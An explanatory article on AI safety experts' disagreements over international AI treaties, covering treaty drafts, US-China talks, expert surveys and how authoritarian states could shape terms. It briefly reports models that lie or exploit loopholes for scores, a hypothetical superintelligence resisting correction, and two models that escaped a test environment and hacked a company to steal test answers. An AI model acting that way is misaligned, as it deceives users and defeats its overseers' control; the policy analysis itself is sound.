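# Why AI safety experts disagree about international treaties, and whether authoritarian states would shape them

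## What would an international AI treaty do, and how close is one?

An international AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or regulates the development of advanced AI. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI (the most capable systems). Researchers and campaigners have drafted several since 2023, mostly because they fear that AI could become dangerous faster than any single government can deal with it. People who share that fear still disagree about whether a treaty is a good idea, and much of the disagreement concerns authoritarian states, whose rulers face few independent checks and cannot be removed by free elections. China matters most among them because it is the closest competitor of the United States in AI. A treaty might achieve little without China, but including China would give its government a say over the rules and a chance to break them in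 secret.

### Why some researchers want states to act together

The fear starts with how developers make AI systems. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights until the model performs well. Engineers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, and they can't set its goals directly or read them from the weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that this leaves a lot of room for misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years. As evidence, they cite current models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in a task to get a good score, despite their developers' efforts.

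Such behaviour is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but Scher and colleagues worry about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A misaligned superintelligence might resist correction and succeed, leaving people unable to correct or stop it, a situation called loss of control. Scher and colleagues think human extinction could plausibly follow, either because the system treated people as an obstacle or because it pursued a goal to which human survival was irrelevant. There might also be little time to notice and fix a mistake. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build the next, and Scher and colleagues expect that substantially superhuman systems might then arrive within months or a few years.

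Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. The case for a treaty does not depend on the most pessimistic estimates. The MIRI researchers are themselves very pessimistic, but they argue that even a 10% chance is far more than governments tolerate from, for instance, the nuclear industry.

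A treaty could do more than a strict national law, because a country that stops alone bears the whole burden of stopping and barely reduces the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the stop elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from late 2025, and no one knows how far the most advanced AI then was from superintelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that because the supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders, a government that wants to check what others are doing will probably need their cooperation anyway.

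### What counts as a treaty

A treaty binds its parties under international law, so a state that breaks one acts illegally even if no court or police force can make it comply. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is hard to get on a contentious issue.

A declaration demands much less of its signatories. Leaders or ministers sign a statement of shared views, and a government that later ignores it suffers embarrassment at most. In a dialogue, governments promise only to talk. A technical standard is an agreement among engineers on how to do something, such as measure the computing that goes into a model or run a safety test. Companies are free to ignore it unless a law or treaty makes it compulsory.

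Most international work on AI so far has produced softer instruments. Scholefield and colleagues list, among others, the OECD's 2019 principles, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the G7's 2023 code of conduct, and they report that researchers commonly complain that such initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally a treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a model a company may train.

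### Three proposals

Most draft treaties identify dangerous systems by their compute, the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run them. They apply rules to systems whose training compute exceeds a set threshold, measured in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations in the whole training run. Drafters use compute because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and because chips are physical objects that a few firms make and that inspectors can count. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the suggested thresholds range ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 FLOP, proposed by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. The top of that range matches the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Any threshold has to keep falling, because better algorithms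 let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to review it, while two other researchers, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, think a revision every couple of months may be necessary.

The mildest of the three is the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend. It would forbid companies to develop models above a compute threshold without rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and corporate governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable, and the length of the pause would depend on the risk. The reasons Scholefield and colleagues report for acting internationally apply to every state whose companies can train such models. However,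 they list only Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having a safety institute or something similar in early 2025, so the network would have to add China to cover the main competitors. The plan's other weakness, which they acknowledge, is the quality of the tests. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's results considerably, and Britain's institute has conceded that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

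MIRI's researchers want a halt, meaning an agreed stop to AI development beyond a stated level for as long as the parties choose. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, governments would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is severe, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much compute to train. People could keep using existing models. Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms could otherwise make the compute limit ineffective. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades. For verification, or checking that other parties comply, governments would find the world's AI chips and bring them into monitored facilities. No one could keep more than the equivalent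 of sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, anywhere else. Sixteen such chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second and running at half capacity, would need roughly four years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about two weeks to reach 10^22, so evading the ban would be much harder than evading monitoring. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. The coalition would aim to include every country, impose sanctions on those that refuse and, if necessary, act to disrupt their projects.

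Plan A sits between the two. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as part of a new scenario, *AI 2040*, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments, the two essential members, together delay superintelligence by about ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Plan A nearly reverses MIRI's emphasis on compute. As contributors and readers described it in the discussion that followed, the parties hold back progress in algorithms while computing power continues to grow, and developers have to make their research ideas public. One reader objected that this raises the stakes of an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough, because it would happen in a world full of data centres. A contributor to the project said he would rather restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms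 advance slowly, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. *AI 2040* also sketches a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would aim for more than 25 years, and one of its authors acknowledged that it might even be better. According to one reader, the project prefers a managed slowdown partly because it expects any such treaty to fall apart eventually.

These designs reflect a disagreement about what people will be able to know in advance. A conditional treaty lets work go ahead unless auditors object, which makes sense if auditors can recognise a dangerous model before it does harm. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can, including regulators, so they would stop first and let governments decide later when to resume. The AI Futures Project is betting that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, can get ahead if AI progress slows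 for ten years. People who think the alignment problem needs fifty years will consider that a poor bet, though it may still seem the best one available to those who think a fifty-year ban could never hold.

### Why nearly all of them need China

How much an AI treaty without China could achieve depends on how far behind China's companies are. If the nearest Chinese developer is six months behind, the treaty's members could slow down for six months before losing their lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. After that, they would face the same dangers from a system over which they had less influence. A longer American lead would allow a longer slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should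 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Chinese developers can buy or rent foreign chips, so their models may not be as far behind.

The second reason is leverage over other states. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both the United States and China could attract nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions if the offers failed. This would be harder for either country if the other worked against it, because governments that refused to sign could turn to the rival power for chips and protection. China would also have little reason to stop while American companies carried on.

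Including China in a treaty would mean giving it influence. MIRI's draft would put the United States and China in charge, on the ground that decision-making should reflect where power actually lies. Scher and colleagues say the draft's drawbacks include giving up the American lead and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse, but they judge those risks smaller than those of the present course. Many of the experts who oppose a treaty accept most of the description above but dispute that a treaty's risks are the smaller ones.

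### Where diplomacy stands

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up repeatedly. After the first meeting, in Beijing, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views from Stanford University's DigiChina project, described the two governments' newly announced consultation channels as having only uncertain promise. By September, officials had held a first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

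At the Washington summit later that week, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to open a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. Before the summit, Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, had described the channel as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. Some compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". That slightly overstates it because, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would have to disclose. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the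 working groups might stop later problems from escalating.

The American name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he signed an order replacing it with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. In American official usage the phrase now covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots, and doesn't refer specifically to the far more capable systems that MIRI's researchers want to prevent. The White House said that China had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese government's own statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

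In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a wire story carried by ChinaTechNews. The talks could help a future treaty, since governments that cannot agree on how to test a model are unlikely to agree on which models to forbid, but they do not oblige either country to develop AI more slowly.

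Accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, describe its outcome differently. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase is weak evidence of what was agreed, because it is vague and comes from a news aggregator. Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that competition between the countries would not affect this.

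On the day of the meeting, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen that the technology was almost completely good, that its bad elements needed careful management, and that the United States opposed regulation that would stifle it. "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," he added. Reports differ on whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, has "robust", a word that would also cover strict domestic laws. Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026) has "globalist" and describes him as defending a national approach against any international governance. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) interprets the remark the same way and contrasts it with Xi's call for the technology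 to remain under human control.

The international reading fits what his administration had said before. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The American position across these statements is fairly consistent. The administration will discuss risks with Beijing directly, exchange warnings, and accept a rule about who gives the order in war, but it objects to handing authority to an international body and to anything that might slow American developers. All three proposals above would slow those developers at least some of the time, and the conditional treaty and MIRI's halt would also give outsiders a veto.

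The two governments have kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne reported that Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quoted a consultant who thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and suggested that the leaders might start with the easy subjects to build trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where unresolved issues include import duties and the tariff truce that expires in January.

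## How divided are AI safety experts about treaties?

No published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers whether they support an international AI treaty. Claims that most of them favour or oppose one are generalisations from interviews, petitions and online arguments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), which discusses when states could safely relax such an agreement, suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about what the risks are and how best to address each one. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority. The survey would not measure support for a treaty, but it might show whether experts agree on the problem a treaty should solve.

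The word "experts" here covers at least three groups. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI under control or how to govern it, and most of them already take the risk seriously. Machine learning researchers are a much larger group who work on AI of every kind, and many have never worked on safety. The 2023 survey of people from leading AI conferences drew on this larger group. Foreign policy and national security experts know more about treaties and about China, but usually less about how AI works. Surveys of safety specialists tend to cover the likelihood of catastrophe, when very capable AI will arrive, or where money should go. The best recent numbers on international agreements therefore come from foreign policy experts, and they are weak evidence of what safety researchers want.

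### Seventeen interviews from 2023 and 2024

The closest thing to direct evidence from the safety field is *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI published in 2024. It summarises old interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked how human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe, how the safety community might succeed in preventing one, and what mistakes the community had made. None of the standard questions mentioned a treaty.

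Three respondents thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one favoured a pause. This is weak evidence that the field is hostile to one, because not every subject came up in every interview and the other thirteen respondents may have held any view. Respondents also named sensible regulation as one of the main ways the community might prevent disaster, and some counted the community's past neglect of policy among its errors. One respondent, the AI researcher David Krueger, thought people were "really bad at solving global coordination problems" and pointed to decades of inadequate action on climate change. He may doubt that governments can cooperate and still badly want them to.

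The interviewer sought people who varied in opinion and background, were senior, and were easy to reach. The interviewer also invited staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers later drafted the strictest of the treaties described above, but no one was available. The sample therefore leaned against a halt, since it left out the organisation most likely to defend one, even though many respondents criticised it. The interviews also date from the time of GPT-4, when a halt would have stopped much weaker systems than those debated now.

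### What foreign policy and security experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes abroad from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of them covering every section. Of the 232 people who described themselves, 84% lived in North America and 17%, or about 40 people, gave AI or computer science research as their main field. Far more considered themselves familiar with international relations or global governance (73%) than with technical developments in AI (39%).

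Brandt and Segal asked respondents to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how coherent the world's governance of AI would be in 2035. More than 80% chose a number below 50, and the median was 29. A plurality thought a deal between the United States and China would be the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral agreement. More than 70% thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition, and 43% thought it would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that this 43% had in mind Cold War arms control, which limited how many states could have the weapons.

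None of these questions asked what respondents wanted to happen, so someone who wants a treaty but expects none would give the same low score as someone who expects none and is relieved. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, a summary of the results, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But the full results show only that more than 70% believe an accident would push governance towards coherence if one happened.

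A second survey dealt more directly with the fears behind treaty proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026, including current and former officials, military officers, and academic and technical specialists. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a third of respondents expected that within ten years AI would operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 in which AI causes at least ten million deaths.

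The researchers also asked how much risk of such a catastrophe respondents would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release accompanying the results on 2 September, describes that limit as their tolerance for continuing to pursue global AI leadership. The result is striking because the respondents' careers have been about national advantage. But they also ranked misuse by adversaries as the leading threat to the United States, with 72% placing it in their top three. Someone with both worries has reason to want a treaty with China but also to distrust it.

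The survey question closest to the topic of treaties was about nuclear command systems, where 72% supported confidence-building measures, 62% supported red lines on particular uses of AI, and 59% supported "AI-enhanced treaty verification". The last figure measures support for using AI to help check compliance with treaties, not support for a treaty that limits AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey, though this is not evidence that anyone distorted the answers.

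### What company staff were willing to sign

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

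The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to have one later, with support from a third party.

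A petition shows only the minimum its signers agree on. People who would welcome a treaty now could sign this one, as could people who hope nobody ever needs the tools. It also gives no information about colleagues who declined to sign. Many of the signers may be machine learning engineers rather than safety specialists, so the 1,200 are not a reliable sample of AI safety researchers.

An earlier petition, from late 2025, asked for much more. Scher and colleagues recount that tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, reports in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that he offered the petition to the chief executives of all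 the leading American AI companies and none signed. Amodei, who would ask for the means to slow down in 2026, was therefore among those who did not sign. Fear for their careers may also keep some people from signing. Tegmark describes an employee of a top company who said he would have signed but for the professional consequences. An OpenAI researcher who disagreed with the petition replied that colleagues who wanted to sign should do so and would not suffer for it, though other commenters doubted that anyone could guarantee that.

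### Where people stand in public

Tegmark's essay describes two camps. People in the first think superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own company or country to build it first and try to do so safely. People in the second think nobody should race to build it. He says the first camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until they satisfy independent experts.

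Tegmark's division identifies a real dispute, but it doesn't cover everyone. One commenter complained that it left out his position, which was to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and oppose a unilateral stop by a relatively responsible developer. Others worried that asking people which side they were on would turn a policy disagreement into a feud. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, also describes a range of views rather than two sides. On treaties in particular, experts hold at least four positions.

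Some people, including MIRI's researchers, want a treaty as soon as governments will sign one. So does Pause AI US, a grassroots group that Shapira describes in *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers* as dedicated to an international treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to proceed. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown rather than a complete stop. When it launched its proposal in July, it called for a deal between "all major world powers", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Supporters of a treaty are not necessarily optimistic about diplomacy. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist, and describe stages by which governments might work up to it.

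The statement that the company staff signed is more cautious. It calls for building the tools for a slowdown and deciding later whether to use them. This overlaps with the view that developers should pause at some point but not yet, which *AI pause the case for ASAP* describes in order to dispute. People who hold this view argue that a later pause would give safety researchers more capable AI to work with. They also think that public patience for a pause is limited, and that using it up before the models are dangerous could cause a backlash if nothing bad then happened. The plan depends on someone recognising the last safe moment and on the tools being ready by then, so even people who favour a later pause have good reason to want the tools early.

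A third group would like a treaty, expects the attempt to fail, and prepares for a race. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, argued for this position in his October 2026 essay "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that companies, their employees and even countries should stop developing dangerous AI whether or not their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument in terms of two plans. "Plan A" is any effort to get a global pause, not just the AI Futures Project's proposal of that name. "Plan C" is everything else, chiefly having the companies most concerned about alignment stay ahead and spend their lead on safety.

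Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks Plan C amounts to an ordinary race. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it to openly nationalist calls for American dominance and finds the same reasoning in both: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He says the tone is different but the actions are alike. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said he had repeatedly called a mutual pause that includes governments his first choice. His second choice is a pause that the more safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Buterin's criticism still applies to what Alexander would have those companies do if neither pause could be arranged, but it would be wrong to count Alexander as an opponent of treaties.

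Some people oppose a pause or ban, for different reasons. The OpenAI researcher who answered Tegmark supports thoughtful regulation but thinks a ban on superintelligence would be too vague to enforce well and would lead companies or nations to develop AI in secret. Two writers known as janus and antra oppose a pause because it would give governments and committees more power, according to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, whose author disagrees with them. Nora Belrose, one of the 17 interviewees, has also argued against a pause, partly because of what enforcing it would involve. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) accepts that superintelligence carries an existential risk but thinks never building it would be worse than taking a moderate risk of that kind. The public record doesn't show how many safety researchers agree with any of them.

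### Three disagreements that people confuse

"Do you support a treaty?" can mean at least three things: whether the world would be better with one, whether governments could agree on one and keep to it, or whether people who worry about AI should spend their time campaigning for one. Many arguments that seem to be about the first question are about the other two.

Alexander and Mowshowitz, for example, both think that a global pause would be the best outcome but probably won't happen. Mowshowitz calls the pause's unlikelihood Alexander's strongest point. They disagree about campaigning. Alexander argues that a global pause needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and technology for verification, while a careful race needs companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people resign in protest, the public may become more alarmed, but the companies they leave may become more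 reckless. Mowshowitz replies that most of the actions in question help both plans to some degree, and that resignations that raise the alarm have worked. The effect of a particular resignation probably depends on who leaves and who replaces them, and neither writer can measure that.

People also confuse a unilateral pause with a treaty. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company pauses its work on capabilities, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the others don't follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams at first, then adapt the definition to what other companies and countries do, so a unilateral pause could lead to an agreement. Irving also disputes that it is simpler to ask a company to promise to pause if others do. To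 keep that promise, its managers would have to judge ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) discussed the narrower question of whether money and work should go to alignment or to slowing AI down. They exchanged private drafts and revised them until neither wanted to change anything more, and they persuaded each other on many points. Two people are weak evidence about a whole field, but their experience suggests that some of this disagreement is shallower than it looks.

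Some of the disagreement is about whether a halt would be good. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) lists points on which people around Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, had seemed to disagree with her in recent months. Her first point is that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She argues that a badly designed rule would usually just slow things down by accident, and that the harm from this is tiny compared with the harm from doing too little. Her second is that a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She also thinks that involving the public is less dangerous than her acquaintances believe. The list is one person's impression and contains no counts,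 but it suggests that doubts about stopping AI are common even among people close to someone who wants to stop it.

Her second point contradicts wolajacy, who argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once a pause had frightened investors. Wolajacy expects that AI would then improve only as fast as computer chips did. Investors may well stay away for years, but a slump of ten or twenty years would delay the benefits of superintelligence rather than lose them permanently. If superintelligence is as valuable as wolajacy believes, later governments and companies will have a strong reason to try again, which is roughly Grace's argument.

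The three questions also differ in what could change someone's mind. A successful trial of inspections might persuade a person who doubts that China would comply. But for someone who thinks a global AI authority would be dangerous, the same trial would make that danger more likely. Judging by their public statements, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are closer to the first person. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, both favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

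### The objections about authoritarian states

Fear of authoritarian rule does not place anyone in a particular camp. In Tegmark's account, "China" is one of the reasons people give for racing, and "1984" is one of the reasons others give for not racing. The objections to a treaty that involve authoritarian states are also separate from each other, and it is hard to hold all of them at full strength. A treaty too weak to uncover a secret Chinese project, for example, is unlikely to be strong enough to police every computer in the world. The main ones are these:

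- China and similar states would help write the treaty, and might demand terms that protect their own control over information or weaken outside scrutiny.
- An authoritarian government might sign and then continue in secret, while democracies with a free press and independent courts found it harder to cheat.
- Enforcing limits on chips and research could give rulers new powers of surveillance, and in the worst case contribute to lock-in, a political order so entrenched that later generations cannot change it.
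- Democracies would give up a lead that they could otherwise use to make AI safer or to keep authoritarian states from dominating it.
- If the treaty broke down, an authoritarian state might resume development sooner than its rivals, or from a stronger position than it had before.

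## How could authoritarian governments shape a treaty's terms?

An authoritarian government could start influencing an AI treaty before negotiations opened and continue after everyone had signed. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, warn that such agreements would let authoritarian-minded countries work together to weaken international norms, as they think Russia and China have done with norms for the internet. They are sceptical that AI could be catastrophic, but people who fear a catastrophe can share this worry. The internet is a good test of it because Russia has been proposing UN agreements on the subject since 1998, often with China's support, and enough of those efforts have ended to compare the results with what Russia wanted.

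### The routes of influence

Before a treaty can be drafted, someone has to persuade a group of states to open negotiations and agree on the subject. In the UN General Assembly, a simple majority of those voting can start the process, even if the countries with most of the relevant technology vote against it. The choice of subject matters because a committee on criminal uses of AI will produce a very different treaty from one on loss of control.

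The government that writes the first draft gets another advantage, because other delegations have to find allies for every change they want. Small delegations may not have the staff to challenge each article, so they may accept wording they would not have chosen themselves.

Most UN bodies give each state one vote, so Nauru's counts as much as China's. This helps any government that has many allies or can win them with loans and infrastructure. Under consensus rules, numbers matter less, and one delegation can hold up the rest. For example, *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) reports that in UN talks on cybersecurity, China had a paragraph about states' responsibility for hackers operating from their territory removed from the final report. But consensus has frustrated authoritarian governments too. Russia hoped that an expert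 group convened in 2004 would lead to a treaty on information security, but the group ended in deadlock. A government generally does best with majority voting when it wants something new and with consensus when it wants to stop something.

Vague definitions let governments sign the same text and mean different things by it. To most Western officials, "security" on the internet means protecting computers and networks from attack. A 2009 agreement among Russia, China and four Central Asian states also treated information as a threat if it distorted people's perception of the political system. "Sovereignty" can also cover anything from a ban on hacking another country's ministries to a right to censor. An AI treaty would need to define words like "safe", and McBride and Thierer ask who would decide what they mean. A rule against AI systems that endanger social stability might refer to riots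 in one country and to criticism of the government in another.

A treaty organisation also needs permanent staff, who prepare documents, advise on what the rules mean and, in an AI treaty, might choose the inspectors. Around 2020, Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communications. International officials are supposed to serve the organisation rather than their own government, so nationality alone is weak evidence of government influence. Member states can change the leadership. In 2022 they elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to run the ITU. She received 139 votes and her Russian opponent received 25.

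Some governments can also shape a treaty's terms because the treaty would fail without them. If the other parties thought an AI treaty without China was pointless, China could decline to join until it got better terms, even without a formal veto.

### Why the more frightened side may concede more

How much an indispensable party can extract depends on what each side expects to get if the talks fail (its outside option). Economists often analyse this with a rule from John Nash's 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*. In the rule's simplest form, each side receives the value of its outside option, and the two sides split whatever is left equally.

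In an illustrative example, two sides have 100 units to divide. Without an agreement, the first would get 10 and the second 30, so an agreement creates 60 extra units. Each side gets half of these, which leaves the first with 40 units and the second with 60. These numbers are not estimates for the United States or China.

Suppose the first side comes to fear an AI race so much that its outside option falls to minus 20. An agreement now creates 90 extra units (100 + 20 − 30). Each side gets 45 on top of its outside option, which leaves the first side with 25 and the second with 75. The second side's circumstances have not changed, but it gets 15 more units because the first side is more desperate.

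The first side also has more reason to sign than before, because a deal now improves its position by 45 units instead of 30, even though the terms are worse. People who campaign on the dangers of AI may therefore make a treaty more likely but its terms less favourable to their own government if they alarm only that government.

The two main replies both change how well a side would fare without a deal, which is its outside option. If the second side becomes as afraid as the first, they get equal shares, because only the difference between their outside options affects who gets more. A technological lead can help the first side by making having no deal less bad for it.

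| Illustrative case | First side's outside option | Second side's outside option | First side gets | Second side gets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Only the first side fears the race | −20 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| Both sides fear the race | −20 | −20 | 50 | 50 |
| The first side has a large lead and trusts it | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

The lead is worth this much only to a government that thinks it could win the race safely. If American officials believed that whoever built superintelligence would probably lose control of it, a six-month lead would do little to reassure them. They might do better to convince Chinese officials of the danger, which would make both governments more careful and also strengthen the American position.

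The equal split is an assumption, and real negotiators have other sources of strength. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that a negotiator can sometimes get better terms by pointing to a legislature that would reject worse ones. An American president who needs two-thirds of the Senate can do this credibly, but China's leader has no independent legislature to point to. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) shows that a durable agreement can be hard to reach because the longer governments expect to live with the terms, the more reason they have to hold out for good ones. Delay would hurt whichever side was more worried about what AI developers were doing in the meantime.

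The United States does not currently look like the desperate side, given Trump's public enthusiasm for AI. The risk in the example would grow if a future administration became much more alarmed than Beijing is.

### Russia's campaign for a cybercrime treaty

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is probably the best test of the other routes, because Russia used nearly all of them. Russia had helped draft the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, but refused to sign because it objected to an article on cross-border access to data. EU Monitor notes that countries outside the Council of Europe can join only by invitation. Russia and China told non-aligned governments that the Budapest Convention was a tool of Western interests. Many of those governments were suffering from cybercrime and lacked the means to fight it. Pavlova and colleagues think the West offered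 them no alternative that seemed legitimate.

Russia failed to get negotiations on a new cybercrime treaty at a UN crime congress in 2010. A group of experts, convened as a compromise, met seven times without agreeing that a treaty was needed. Russia then took the question to the General Assembly, where a committee voted 85 to 55 in 2018, with 29 abstentions, for a resolution that put cybercrime on the agenda. According to New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018), every country it had classed as favouring an open internet voted no, and nearly every country it had classed as favouring state control voted yes.

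A year later the UN General Assembly voted to set up a drafting committee. Its resolution, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019), passed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Only about two-fifths of the UN's 193 members voted yes, and the resolution would have failed if the abstainers had opposed it. Democracies were split, with India and South Africa supporting Russia's resolution and Brazil and Mexico abstaining.

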